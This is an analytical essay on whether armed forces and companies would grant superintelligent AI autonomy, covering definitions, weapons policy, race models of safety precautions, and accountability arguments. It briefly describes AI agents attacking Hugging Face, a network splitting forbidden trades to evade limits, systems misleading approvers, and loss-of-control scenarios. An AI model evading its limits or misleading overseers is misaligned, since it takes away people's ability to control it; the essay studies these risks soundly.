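# Would armed forces and companies want autonomous superintelligent AI?

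## What the question asks

Superintelligent AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying, and armed forces, intelligence agencies and large firms are its likely customers. People who study AI risk disagree about how much freedom those customers would want it to have. Some expect competition to push customers into letting it make decisions. Others think that anyone who has to answer for losses will use it only for advice and leave decisions to people. A third group expects customers to want systems that do the work themselves and still take orders.

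Suppose a naval officer commands a ship whose air-defence guns can fire either on their own or only after a sailor confirms each target. They stop more missiles when they fire on their own, because nobody spends seconds confirming the target. Or suppose a chief executive buys software that negotiates with suppliers, and it gets better prices when it can sign without waiting for a manager. Both the officer and the executive want the better result, but approval is also how they avoid shooting down an airliner or signing a ruinous contract, so it isn't obvious that either wants to give it up.

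Wanting a capable system is different from wanting one that acts without approval, and both are different from deploying a system that nobody can hold to its limits. An organisation can do the last of these unintentionally if it is wrong about what it bought. The deployment risk is the chance of such a deployment together with the harm that could follow.

### Four things that "autonomous" can mean

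Much of the disagreement is hard to resolve because people define the key terms differently. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that some companies use "agentic AI" for software that coordinates tools and workflows by itself, while others stress natural-language interfaces. Researchers at INSS, part of the US National Defense University, point out that when the terms do not show whether a commander or a machine made a decision, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for it.

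"Autonomous" can refer to at least four properties: capability, agency, freedom from approval and obedience. Capability is how well a system does its tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the tools the system has. An agentive system, usually sold as an "AI agent", has enough agency to plan and take actions towards a goal, while a chatbot only answers questions. Freedom from approval is autonomy in the strict sense, meaning how far a system acts without a person approving, supervising or being able to stop each step. Obedience is whether a system does what the person or organisation it acts for (its principal) wants.

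An agent's agency and autonomy can vary separately. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. It has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has a web browser, a code editor and a file system but must ask before every step has a lot of agency and little autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer with a fixed model and a fixed set of tools can still choose how often the user gets a say.

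Obedience is the property people most often forget, perhaps because they assume it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, where people set out to do harm and the system may work exactly as its designers meant, from misalignment, where the system does harm despite its makers' good intentions. A system that commits an atrocity because a general ordered it to is obedient. A system can also request approval for every step and still mislead the person who gives it, so approval does not guarantee obedience. A principal needs control, meaning the actual ability to direct, limit and stop the system, which is worth much more than a formal right to do so.

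Measurements of autonomy also mix up capability and permission. Most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), so a better score on longer tasks can be mistaken for greater autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a clearer scheme that rates what an agent can technically do separately from how much autonomy its owner allows. The first rating informs the second but does not determine it, and the gap between them shows what an organisation wants.

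One military example of autonomy is the Phalanx, a ship's rapid-firing gun for close defence. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* explains that when too many missiles come in for people to handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. About 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with old-fashioned deterministic software. A navy that uses the automatic setting wants a machine with almost no agency to act without approval for a few minutes in one narrow task, which doesn't imply that it wants software to plan its campaigns.

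OpenAI's own laboratory is close to the opposite case. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of coding agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026, based on the company's list prices, which may differ from what the agents cost it to run. The researchers want a great deal of capability and agency, but they still supervise the agents. They have reason to, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix. Their supervision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep checking the work of a reliable agent.

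### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human involvement at three levels. With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval of each action. With a person on the loop, it acts while someone watches and can intervene. With people out of the loop, it acts without anyone approving its actions or watching to intervene. Engineers have drawn up finer scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank proposed for remote-controlled undersea work.

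The US Department of Defense defines autonomy slightly differently, by who selects the target. Under *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once active, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. The Pentagon's use of "autonomous" therefore covers weapons with a person on the loop as well as those with a person out of it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not, so if an operator tells a weapon to hunt for that model, the weapon selects the targets. A fire-and-forget missile steers itself after launch but can count as semi-autonomous, because a person chose its target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*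 (Horowitz, 2025) sets out to correct the common but mistaken belief that US policy requires a person in the loop for every weapon.

A system's level of autonomy therefore depends on the task and the moment. The Phalanx is at one level when a sailor approves each shot and at another when the crew switches on the algorithm and watches it work. Sometimes the level changes without anyone deciding at that moment to change it. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian developer's claim, reported in June 2026, that ten drones used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers after the drones lost their communications link. If the claim is true, the people who sent the drones had accepted in advance that no person would take part in the decision to attack if the link was lost.

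Software works the same way. Feng and colleagues keep the agent, its tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) the same, and vary only the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any point. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs approval for a risky step, and an observer just monitors. The approver is therefore in the loop for the risky steps and at most on it for the rest. The Pentagon has similar rules for programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since September 2026, that encourages AI coding for its speed but requires review and testing of all AI-generated code, as well as human approval when a change affects safety or security.

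Full autonomy is the far end of the scale, where no person approves the actions or can reliably stop or redirect them. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of general-purpose software agents, but it is harder to defend for weapons. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself, because it carried a processor and cameras and apparently no antenna. Land mines have been fully autonomous in this sense for generations. Nobody has yet had the chance to choose full autonomy combined with high capability and broad agency.

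### Whose wishes count

The question concerns four kinds of actor. Armed forces use force and intelligence agencies mostly produce information, so they make different kinds of error. Firms that buy AI want it for some other business. Firms that build AI sell it, set conditions on its use, and are also among its heaviest users. The builders' objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly about timing. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic regard these weapons as not ready yet, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that they "may prove critical for our national defense".

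Each of these is made up of people with different views. In June 2026, the US president directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). It also describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, which surveyed ten officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's own guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten officials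 are too few to show how common these problems are, but their answers show that people working on AI projects can have concerns even when the minister in charge is enthusiastic.

People involved in military decisions can disagree about autonomy. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, starts from his Ranger platoon's 2009 firefight in Afghanistan and argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons. A politician may want speed and a visible lead over rivals, while an officer has to work with the weapon, and a ministry's lawyers and auditors have their own concerns. "The army wants autonomy" usually describes the position of whichever of these people won the most recent argument. The same is true of a bank whose traders and compliance staff disagree.

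### What counts as evidence of wanting

Statements are the weakest evidence. They are easy to make and usually aimed at an audience, such as voters, rivals or a possible customer. The Pentagon's declaration that it will be an "AI-first" force is compatible with almost any rules about what needs approval.

Written rules count for more, because subordinates have to follow them and somebody had to argue for the wording. But rules can be waived. The Department of Defense directive lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Homeland Security went further in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revision that lets the department's chief AI officer allow even prohibited uses, so long as the exception stays within the law and governmentwide policy. Rules also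 need staff to carry them out. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had authority to hire ten staff in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's report on the GAO audit.

Money is better evidence than either, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. A large order for AI shows that the buyer wants capability, but only the specification shows whether the buyer wanted it to act without approval. Plans also don't count as spending until they are funded. Hegseth has ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) cautions that the budget and purchasing powers he envisions may need action by Congress.

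Choices in which an actor gives up performance, time or revenue to keep control, or gives up control it could have kept, deserve the most weight. OpenAI provides a modest example. Its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, with growth picking up after July, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Part of the rise came from new hiring, but part came from existing researchers who moved over from other work, so OpenAI gave up what they would have done there. Such choices still need careful interpretation. An armed force that lets drones pick targets because the enemy jams every radio link accepts this when the alternative is no drone at all, but it may still prefer a weapon it can call back.

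Intelligence agencies are the hardest to judge on this scale because they publish so little about what they buy or refuse. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, expects agentive systems to reduce large volumes of sensor data to the essentials and, in some cases, to decide without user input. Because this is a hope expressed by someone in the field, it belongs at the bottom of the ranking.

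### What agents can do unaided in late 2026

Organisations already face part of this question, because AI agents can do some work without help. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied widely by kind of task, with 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence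 that the evaluators found most informative, according to the notice at the head of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators also warned that AI cannot yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training a model, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Models also do poorly at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, partly because benchmarks favour tasks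 that a machine can mark. An organisation can therefore already leave an agent alone for some hours with work that is easy to check, though it will often have to redo the result. Handing over decisions that call for judgment is much less likely to work for now.

No system is yet superintelligent, so what armed forces and companies do today is only indirect evidence of what they would do with one that was. It is hard to tell whether this evidence understates or overstates how much autonomy they would want to give it. As systems improve, waiting for human approval wastes more, and an organisation that keeps a person in the decision today may do so only because its agents still make mistakes. But a superintelligent system would also be harder for its owners to check than current systems, and people who are willing to let a gun fire at missiles on its own for two minutes might not want to give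 autonomy to a machine whose plans they cannot follow.

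## The view that competition will force them to hand over control

An admiral may not want to give autonomy to a machine whose plans she cannot follow, but if the enemy's fleet wins battles by letting its systems act without approval, she has to do the same or lose. A chief executive is in a similar position when a competitor's software signs good contracts in seconds while his own waits for a manager. People who expect competition to settle the matter therefore have to show that requiring human approval is enough of a disadvantage to decide who wins, but not that anyone likes giving up control.

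### High stakes, an adversary and little time

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) make the argument in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, while reviewing proposals for keeping advanced AI safe. Their argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, so it covers superintelligent AI as well as AGI that falls short of superintelligence. One proposal is to build only an "oracle", a system that answers questions and takes no other action. An oracle is a strict kind of advisory AI, which recommends or predicts while people decide and act. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that an oracle's owners would keep it limited to answering questions.

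Part of their argument applies even without competition. A system that can act serves its owner better than one that can only talk, so every restriction makes it less useful. Competition makes that a greater disadvantage. In high-frequency trading, algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve a trade. Longer-term investors also gain from acting before their competitors and from using more kinds of information. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that financial firms will quickly adopt most advances towards general AI, with little opportunity for a person to vet every decision. They find the same pressure in weapons. The US military wanted to move the operators of armed robots from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they supervise. Missile defence crews already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

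They generalise from these cases to any broad domain with high stakes, an adversary and a need to act quickly, and they expect autonomous systems to increasingly dominate such domains. The intelligence required depends on the domain, but warfare, fraud detection and corporate management could plausibly use as much as anyone can supply. Once opponents rely on such systems, "one might have little choice but to give increasing amounts of control" to one's own systems.

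The conditions exclude many cases. A tax office can wait for approvals because it has no enemy that gains when it pauses. A navy deciding which ships to buy over the next twenty years has an enemy but plenty of time. The examples are also narrower than the conclusion. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves call missile defences automatic rather than autonomous, because they carry out pre-programmed sequences in a structured environment. People did most of the thinking in advance for both the guns and the trading algorithms, and left the machines to carry out the instructions.

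Supporters of the argument can reply that superintelligent AI would bring time pressure to decisions that now have none. If the enemy's AI revises its campaign plan every ten minutes, a staff that needs a day to approve a plan will find that each one is out of date by the time it is approved. Nobody has been able to test whether replanning that often gives an advantage in war or in markets, and the argument is much weaker if it doesn't.

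### How advice turns into orders

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that even if an organisation formally keeps a person in the loop, that person may lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check the machine's recommendations. One of their examples is APACHE, an expert system that gives medical advice to doctors. As doctors come to trust it, acting on its recommendations automatically may become common practice. A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation then finds it harder to challenge, and eventually the program in effect determines clinical decisions. Another example is a robot that detects hostile snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where it points, giving the robot its own gun would only remove a formality.

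Fear of blame can make this worse. Officials often follow established procedures exactly so that nobody can blame them for the result, and following the recommendations of a highly capable machine would protect them even better. Accountability may therefore not keep people in charge, because an official who has to answer for a decision may prefer to say that the system recommended it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a harder problem, which they take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A superintelligent adviser might choose a plan that no person can understand. Its owner can then trust the plan or give up the benefit of having such an adviser, but giving it up would put the owner at a disadvantage against a competitor who trusts his own adviser.

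These are mostly descriptions of what could happen. The APACHE example is a warning about where trust might lead, and it doesn't show that doctors stopped overruling the program. Deferring to a machine is also different from having no say. A soldier who has fired at every target a robot indicated can still refuse when it indicates a school, but not if the robot does the firing itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy count oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term, as a stepping stone. They deny only that oracles solve the problem by themselves, since an owner can turn one into a free-acting system relatively easily and many owners will have a reason to.

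### Costs, learning and selection

Other writers have added reasons that depend less on split-second timing. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), Omohundro argued that military and economic pressures were driving the rapid development of autonomous systems, and that these would probably behave in harmful ways unless their designers took great care. In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), a post drawn partly from that paper, he identified novel actions as the case where needing human approval is the greatest disadvantage. Most systems at the time followed their programming and left anything new to a person, so they could take new actions only at human speed. The missile-defence example doesn't cover this case, because a gun crew can settle its rules in advance. A machine that needs permission whenever it meets something unforeseen is slowest just when the enemy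 has done something surprising.

The US Air Force had reached a similar view. *The Impact of AI and Robotics* (2014), a set of slides, quotes a 2010 Air Force report that promises significant time advantages over adversaries limited to human planning. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the Air Force's chief scientist also thought that reducing the need for manpower had the greatest potential to cut costs. Savings give an organisation a reason to automate even when nothing is urgent. But it can save money and still require human approval, because one officer can approve attacks by several pilotless aircraft.

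Kaj Sotala returned to the subject in 2018 and described a possible "race to the bottom of human control", in which states or businesses reduce human control of their AI systems to get an edge over competitors. Because an edge is relative, each competitor needs to give up only a little more control than the last, and all of them can end up giving up far more than any would have alone. Sotala expected this to happen without sufficient regulation. A country can require all its banks to have a person approve certain trades, and then no bank loses by complying, but rival states have no authority above them to impose such a rule.

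Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave a different kind of reason in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He agrees that an AI that acts will beat one that waits for people to act on its advice. He argues that it will also be better at thinking, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, which outside tools and databases to consult, and which experiments to run. If he is right, even a buyer who wants only good advice has a reason to buy an agent.

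This seems to be the most durable of the additions, because it doesn't depend on an adversary or time pressure. But it is an argument for giving AI agency, and it leaves open whether organisations would let their agents take consequential actions without approval.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI could gain control without anyone deliberately choosing to hand it over. He says AI meets the conditions for evolution because systems differ, developers carry successful traits into the next generation, and the systems that serve their users best in competition spread fastest. In his account, companies and armed forces that automate more of their work pull ahead, and the others copy them or shrink. Cautious organisations may stay cautious, but they gradually lose influence.

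However, a firm that gives its purchasing to an unreliable agent can go bankrupt faster than one that pays for a manager's time, so competition favours handing over control only where the gains exceed the losses from failures. This kind of selection also requires many competitors that can fail. Shops often close, but states rarely disappear because they adopted a technology slowly, so the theory fits a crowded market better than a handful of great powers.

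*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to the public, and each institution that adapts puts pressure on the others. An army of obedient machines doesn't need recruits, so a government that commands one needs its citizens' consent less. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentator reports knowing of no good proposed solution. Still, this isn't obviously a reason for an armed force or a company to hold back, since a general who keeps full command of his machines may have what he wants even as the population loses its influence over him.

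### An actor with nothing to lose

In all these cases an organisation gives up control because it hopes to benefit. The economist James Miller, cited by Sotala and Yampolskiy, considers people who expect to do very badly whatever they choose. Someone close to death, from illness or because his side is losing a war, may release a system that he believes is dangerous.

Suppose a ruler thinks he has a 2% chance of surviving the war if nothing changes. His engineers tell him that their AI might save him, but that it will more probably run out of control and kill him along with many others. If he puts his chance of surviving with the AI at 10%, releasing it makes him five times as likely to live. A sane, well-informed ruler could rationally choose to release it if he valued his own survival above nearly everything else.

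Few people are in that position at any one time, and most of them don't have an advanced AI. But the argument undermines the common reassurance that nobody who understood the danger would release such a system. A careful armed force might build the system in peacetime and keep it locked up, but whoever is in charge when a war is going worst would then decide whether to release it. The best protection may be the engineers and officers around that leader, since those who expect to survive a defeat have good reason to disobey the order. It therefore matters a great deal whether one person can release the system alone.

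### A race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically, as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random from a range starting at 0, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

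A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For Miller's desperate ruler, e is at least 1, because defeat and disaster both kill him. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

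They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', a team of capability x chooses

s = x / (1 + e(n − 1))

or complete safety if that fraction reaches 1. More rivals and more enmity both make the denominator larger and the precautions smaller.

If two teams' capabilities are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and e = 1, the formula gives s = x/2. This is a team's best choice when its rival follows the same rule. A rival of capability y then scores y/2, so a team of capability x that chooses safety s wins if y/2 is less than x − s. The probability of this is 2(x − s) when x − s is between 0 and 1/2. Since losing has a payoff of zero at e = 1, the team's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its chance of a working AI, or 2s(x − s), which is largest when s is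 half of x. A team of capability 0.8 therefore chooses safety 0.4, and if it wins, its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

Both teams follow the same rule, so the more capable one always wins. The winner's average capability is 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3. With five teams, the rule becomes s = x/5. The winner's average capability rises to 5/6, but its average safety falls to 1/6, so the chance of disaster rises to 5/6.

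The same formula gives the following chances of disaster for other values. The top of the capability range measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on precautions.

| Capability range | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 44% |
| 0 to 4 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 4.0% |

The last row goes against the usual intuition that more teams make a race riskier. When skill matters a lot, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of a smaller group.

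Every team would do better if they could all agree on complete safety. In the first two-team case, one AI would then certainly work, and each team, before learning its own capability, would have a 1/2 chance of owning it. In the race, the chance that any AI works is 1/3, so each team's chance of owning a working one is 1/6. Neither team can fix this alone, because taking more care would make it more likely to lose.

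In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows even its own capability, because both then choose complete safety. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's, since a leader who knows a rival is close has to cut corners to stay ahead.

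The teams in the model do not decide who approves what, so applying the model to autonomy means treating a low s as the release of a system that people have not checked or cannot stop. On that reading, no team wants a machine beyond its control, and each would give something up to avoid one, but they deploy it because the alternative is to let a rival win. The model therefore describes deployment risk and gives no evidence that armed forces or companies want full autonomy for its own sake.

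Its results depend above all on the assumption that safety reduces speed, with every unit of precaution taking a whole unit off the score. This is plausible when the precaution is a six-month delay for testing, but less so when an unchecked agent makes mistakes that lose the contest. OpenAI's researchers know about such mistakes from having to repair work that looked finished. If supervision improves performance, a team that wants to win will supervise, and competition will encourage supervision until the system is good enough that checking only slows the team down.

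The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. The winner takes precautions only because its own carelessness would hurt it, and the losers can't protect themselves by dropping out. If a failure hurt only the team that caused it, a sensible rival might let the careless team go first and see what happened. If it mostly hurt outsiders, the winner would have even less reason to be careful. The model covers only widely shared harm, but real AI failures range from a bad contract, which the buyer pays for, to a war that kills people in neutral countries.

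In the model, a single winner also takes the whole prize, and the teams choose their precautions without negotiating or inspecting one another. Both assumptions make the race fiercer than most real ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest relaxing these conditions by building trust, merging projects and agreeing to take more care than the teams would at equilibrium.

### When the better team can lose

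In later models, the highest score does not always win. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. A number m, for decisiveness, sets how reliably a small lead produces victory. If one state leads by 0.1 in net performance, its chance of winning is about 52% at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit as m approaches infinity.

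Emery-Xu and colleagues find that less decisive races are safer in most cases. A state usually won't give up precautions to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points, because that is a poor trade. They also qualify the finding about states' knowledge of each other's capabilities. With that knowledge, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and take fewer precautions. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had only 4 of these missiles, compared with its own 40.

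Emery-Xu and colleagues see the effect of decisiveness in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on fission. Once the estimates had narrowed, the US government spent heavily and went ahead with the Trinity test despite Edward Teller's early fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

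Competition should push hardest towards autonomy where decisiveness (m) is highest. When a ship is under missile attack, a few seconds can determine whether it survives, so m is very high and the crew will switch on the automatic setting. A company choosing a product strategy rarely loses much by waiting a day, so its board can read the proposal first. Whether the race to superintelligent AI is more like the first case or the second depends on how long a lead in AI lasts and what its owner can do with it, and researchers disagree about both.

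Robert Trager also worked with Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe on *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can wait until they understand a technology better. They find that a state which is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The danger comes from a very hostile state that is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners on safety. They also warn that safer technology can tempt states to deploy riskier versions of it than they otherwise would. If the same is true of control over AI, an armed force that learns to supervise its AI agents better may respond by giving them more freedom.

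A leader may be able to dissuade a rival from taking such risks by offering it a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the gains from leading are large, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them. Competition can therefore make states reckless, but under narrow conditions it can also lead them to a deal.

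### Sabotage and promises

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to slow a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes it as a regime in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A state that expects sabotage gains little by rushing its project, because it would lose the prize that goes to the winner in the race model.

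This kind of deterrence applies to bids for dominance, and most grants of autonomy are much smaller. A navy that lets its drones choose their own targets or a bank that automates its trading is unlikely to provoke an attack on a data centre. The threat of sabotage also could speed up a race to automate defence, even as it slows the race for dominance, because defending a data centre involves high stakes, an adversary and very little time. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that these conditions favour autonomous systems.

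Deterring something is also hard when nobody can see it. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, compare inspecting AI with inspections under the treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, and methods for examining a model's inner workings cannot yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

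A state could instead try to make its rivals less afraid of losing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They mainly want to prevent a frightened rival from starting a war, but they note that the same fear might lead foreign governments to develop and deploy AI more recklessly. If reassurance lowers enmity, it also lowers the pressure to cut corners. The effect could be small. In a model with two teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, halving enmity from its maximum reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 56%.

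Any state can promise restraint, so Patell and Guest look for signals that would require a greater sacrifice from an aggressive state than from a restrained one. Spending money now doesn't work well, because a state that plans to dominate others has even more to gain from seeming harmless and will spend it too. A state could stake its reputation instead, but one that no longer needs other countries may not care what they think of it. Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about placing assets in escrow, so that the United States would lose them if it broke its word, but the assets might have to be enormous. A new president could also have different aims from the one who made the promise. They think these problems shrink if rivals aren't sure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it, because modest reassurance may then be enough to stop them from attacking.

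The most complete reassurance would be to make the threatening action impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, or AI that has them but reliably refuses to use them even when its operator asks. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals that reliable, and a rival would have trouble confirming that no second, secret system existed. A government that reassured its enemies this way would also give up some control, because its AI would disobey some orders its own commanders might give.

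## The view that people who answer for losses will keep AI advisory

In the race models, each armed force or company is a single player that chooses how much precaution to take. In a real organisation, individuals make that choice, and they can lose their jobs, money or lives if it goes wrong. Some therefore expect directors and generals to use all the advice a machine can give but keep the decisions for themselves.

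### A founder's case for advice only

Kaj Sotala encountered this argument in 2016 while defending his views on high-stakes domains in an online discussion. It came from the co-founder of a start-up that had raised more than $75 million. The co-founder agreed that firms like to automate, but thought the usual examples involved either specialised tasks or mistakes whose consequences fell on somebody else.

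Frying burgers is a specialised task that restaurant chains have already broken into steps simple enough for a teenager to learn, so a machine can do it too. If the machine doesn't work, the restaurant goes back to paying someone $10 an hour. But if a machine sets corporate strategy and its new product fails, the company loses hundreds of millions of dollars and finds out only after the money is gone. The founder gave Uber as an example of a company that leaves others to deal with mistakes. When an Uber driver crashes, the driver has to handle the consequences, and the founder expected the same for the owner of a self-driving car.

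In strategy and war, the tasks are not specialised and decision-makers suffer from their own mistakes. If an AI strategist blunders, shareholders can hold the directors personally to account, and the company's insurer may refuse to pay because management deliberately removed itself from the decision. A firm whose AI misses a huge fraud may go bankrupt, and a commander whose AI misjudges a battle may die. The founder also expected even superhuman systems to make more errors than people for a long time while the technology matured. AI would therefore spread through these fields as an adviser.

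The founder's main evidence was personal experience of investors and senior managers, who were terrified of additional risk. The founder admitted that this was anecdotal, and it comes from business rather than from an army. But venture investors fund start-ups knowing that many will fail, so they are probably afraid of losses they couldn't defend. If so, the argument depends on what boards, courts and insurers consider reasonable, and that can change.

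The claim about error rates also limits the argument, because a machine that makes worse strategic mistakes than a competent director is not superintelligent. The founder gives a good reason to expect caution while the technology is immature, but a weaker reason to expect it later.

### Sotala's replies

Sotala answered that financial firms already let software trade sums large enough to ruin them. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost $440 million of its own money in under an hour because of a software fault. Another participant objected that traders watch these systems carefully and limit what they can do. In most of them, the sophisticated part is an oracle that only predicts prices, and simple code turns its predictions into trades. Sotala replied that the overall situation is much the same if the limits are also software.

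The objection is correct about the design, but no person considers the oracle's advice before the trade happens. So firms that bear their own losses will give up approving trades, at least when waiting would mean missing them. But these firms could open and correct the code of the programs they used. Engineers can't yet correct a large neural network that way, and if a limit on trade size got in a network's way, it could learn to split one forbidden trade into two permitted ones. The trading example therefore doesn't show that accountable people would let a system they don't understand run the company.

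Sotala also observed that human strategists make mistakes just as large. This is right about expected loss, since a board should compare the machine with the person it would replace. But directors also care about blame, and a board can more easily defend hiring a respected executive who failed than handing the job to a machine that failed. This difference may not last, because following normal practice is the safest defence against blame, and using the machine could become normal practice. Accountability therefore slows the first companies to trust the machine much more than the later ones.

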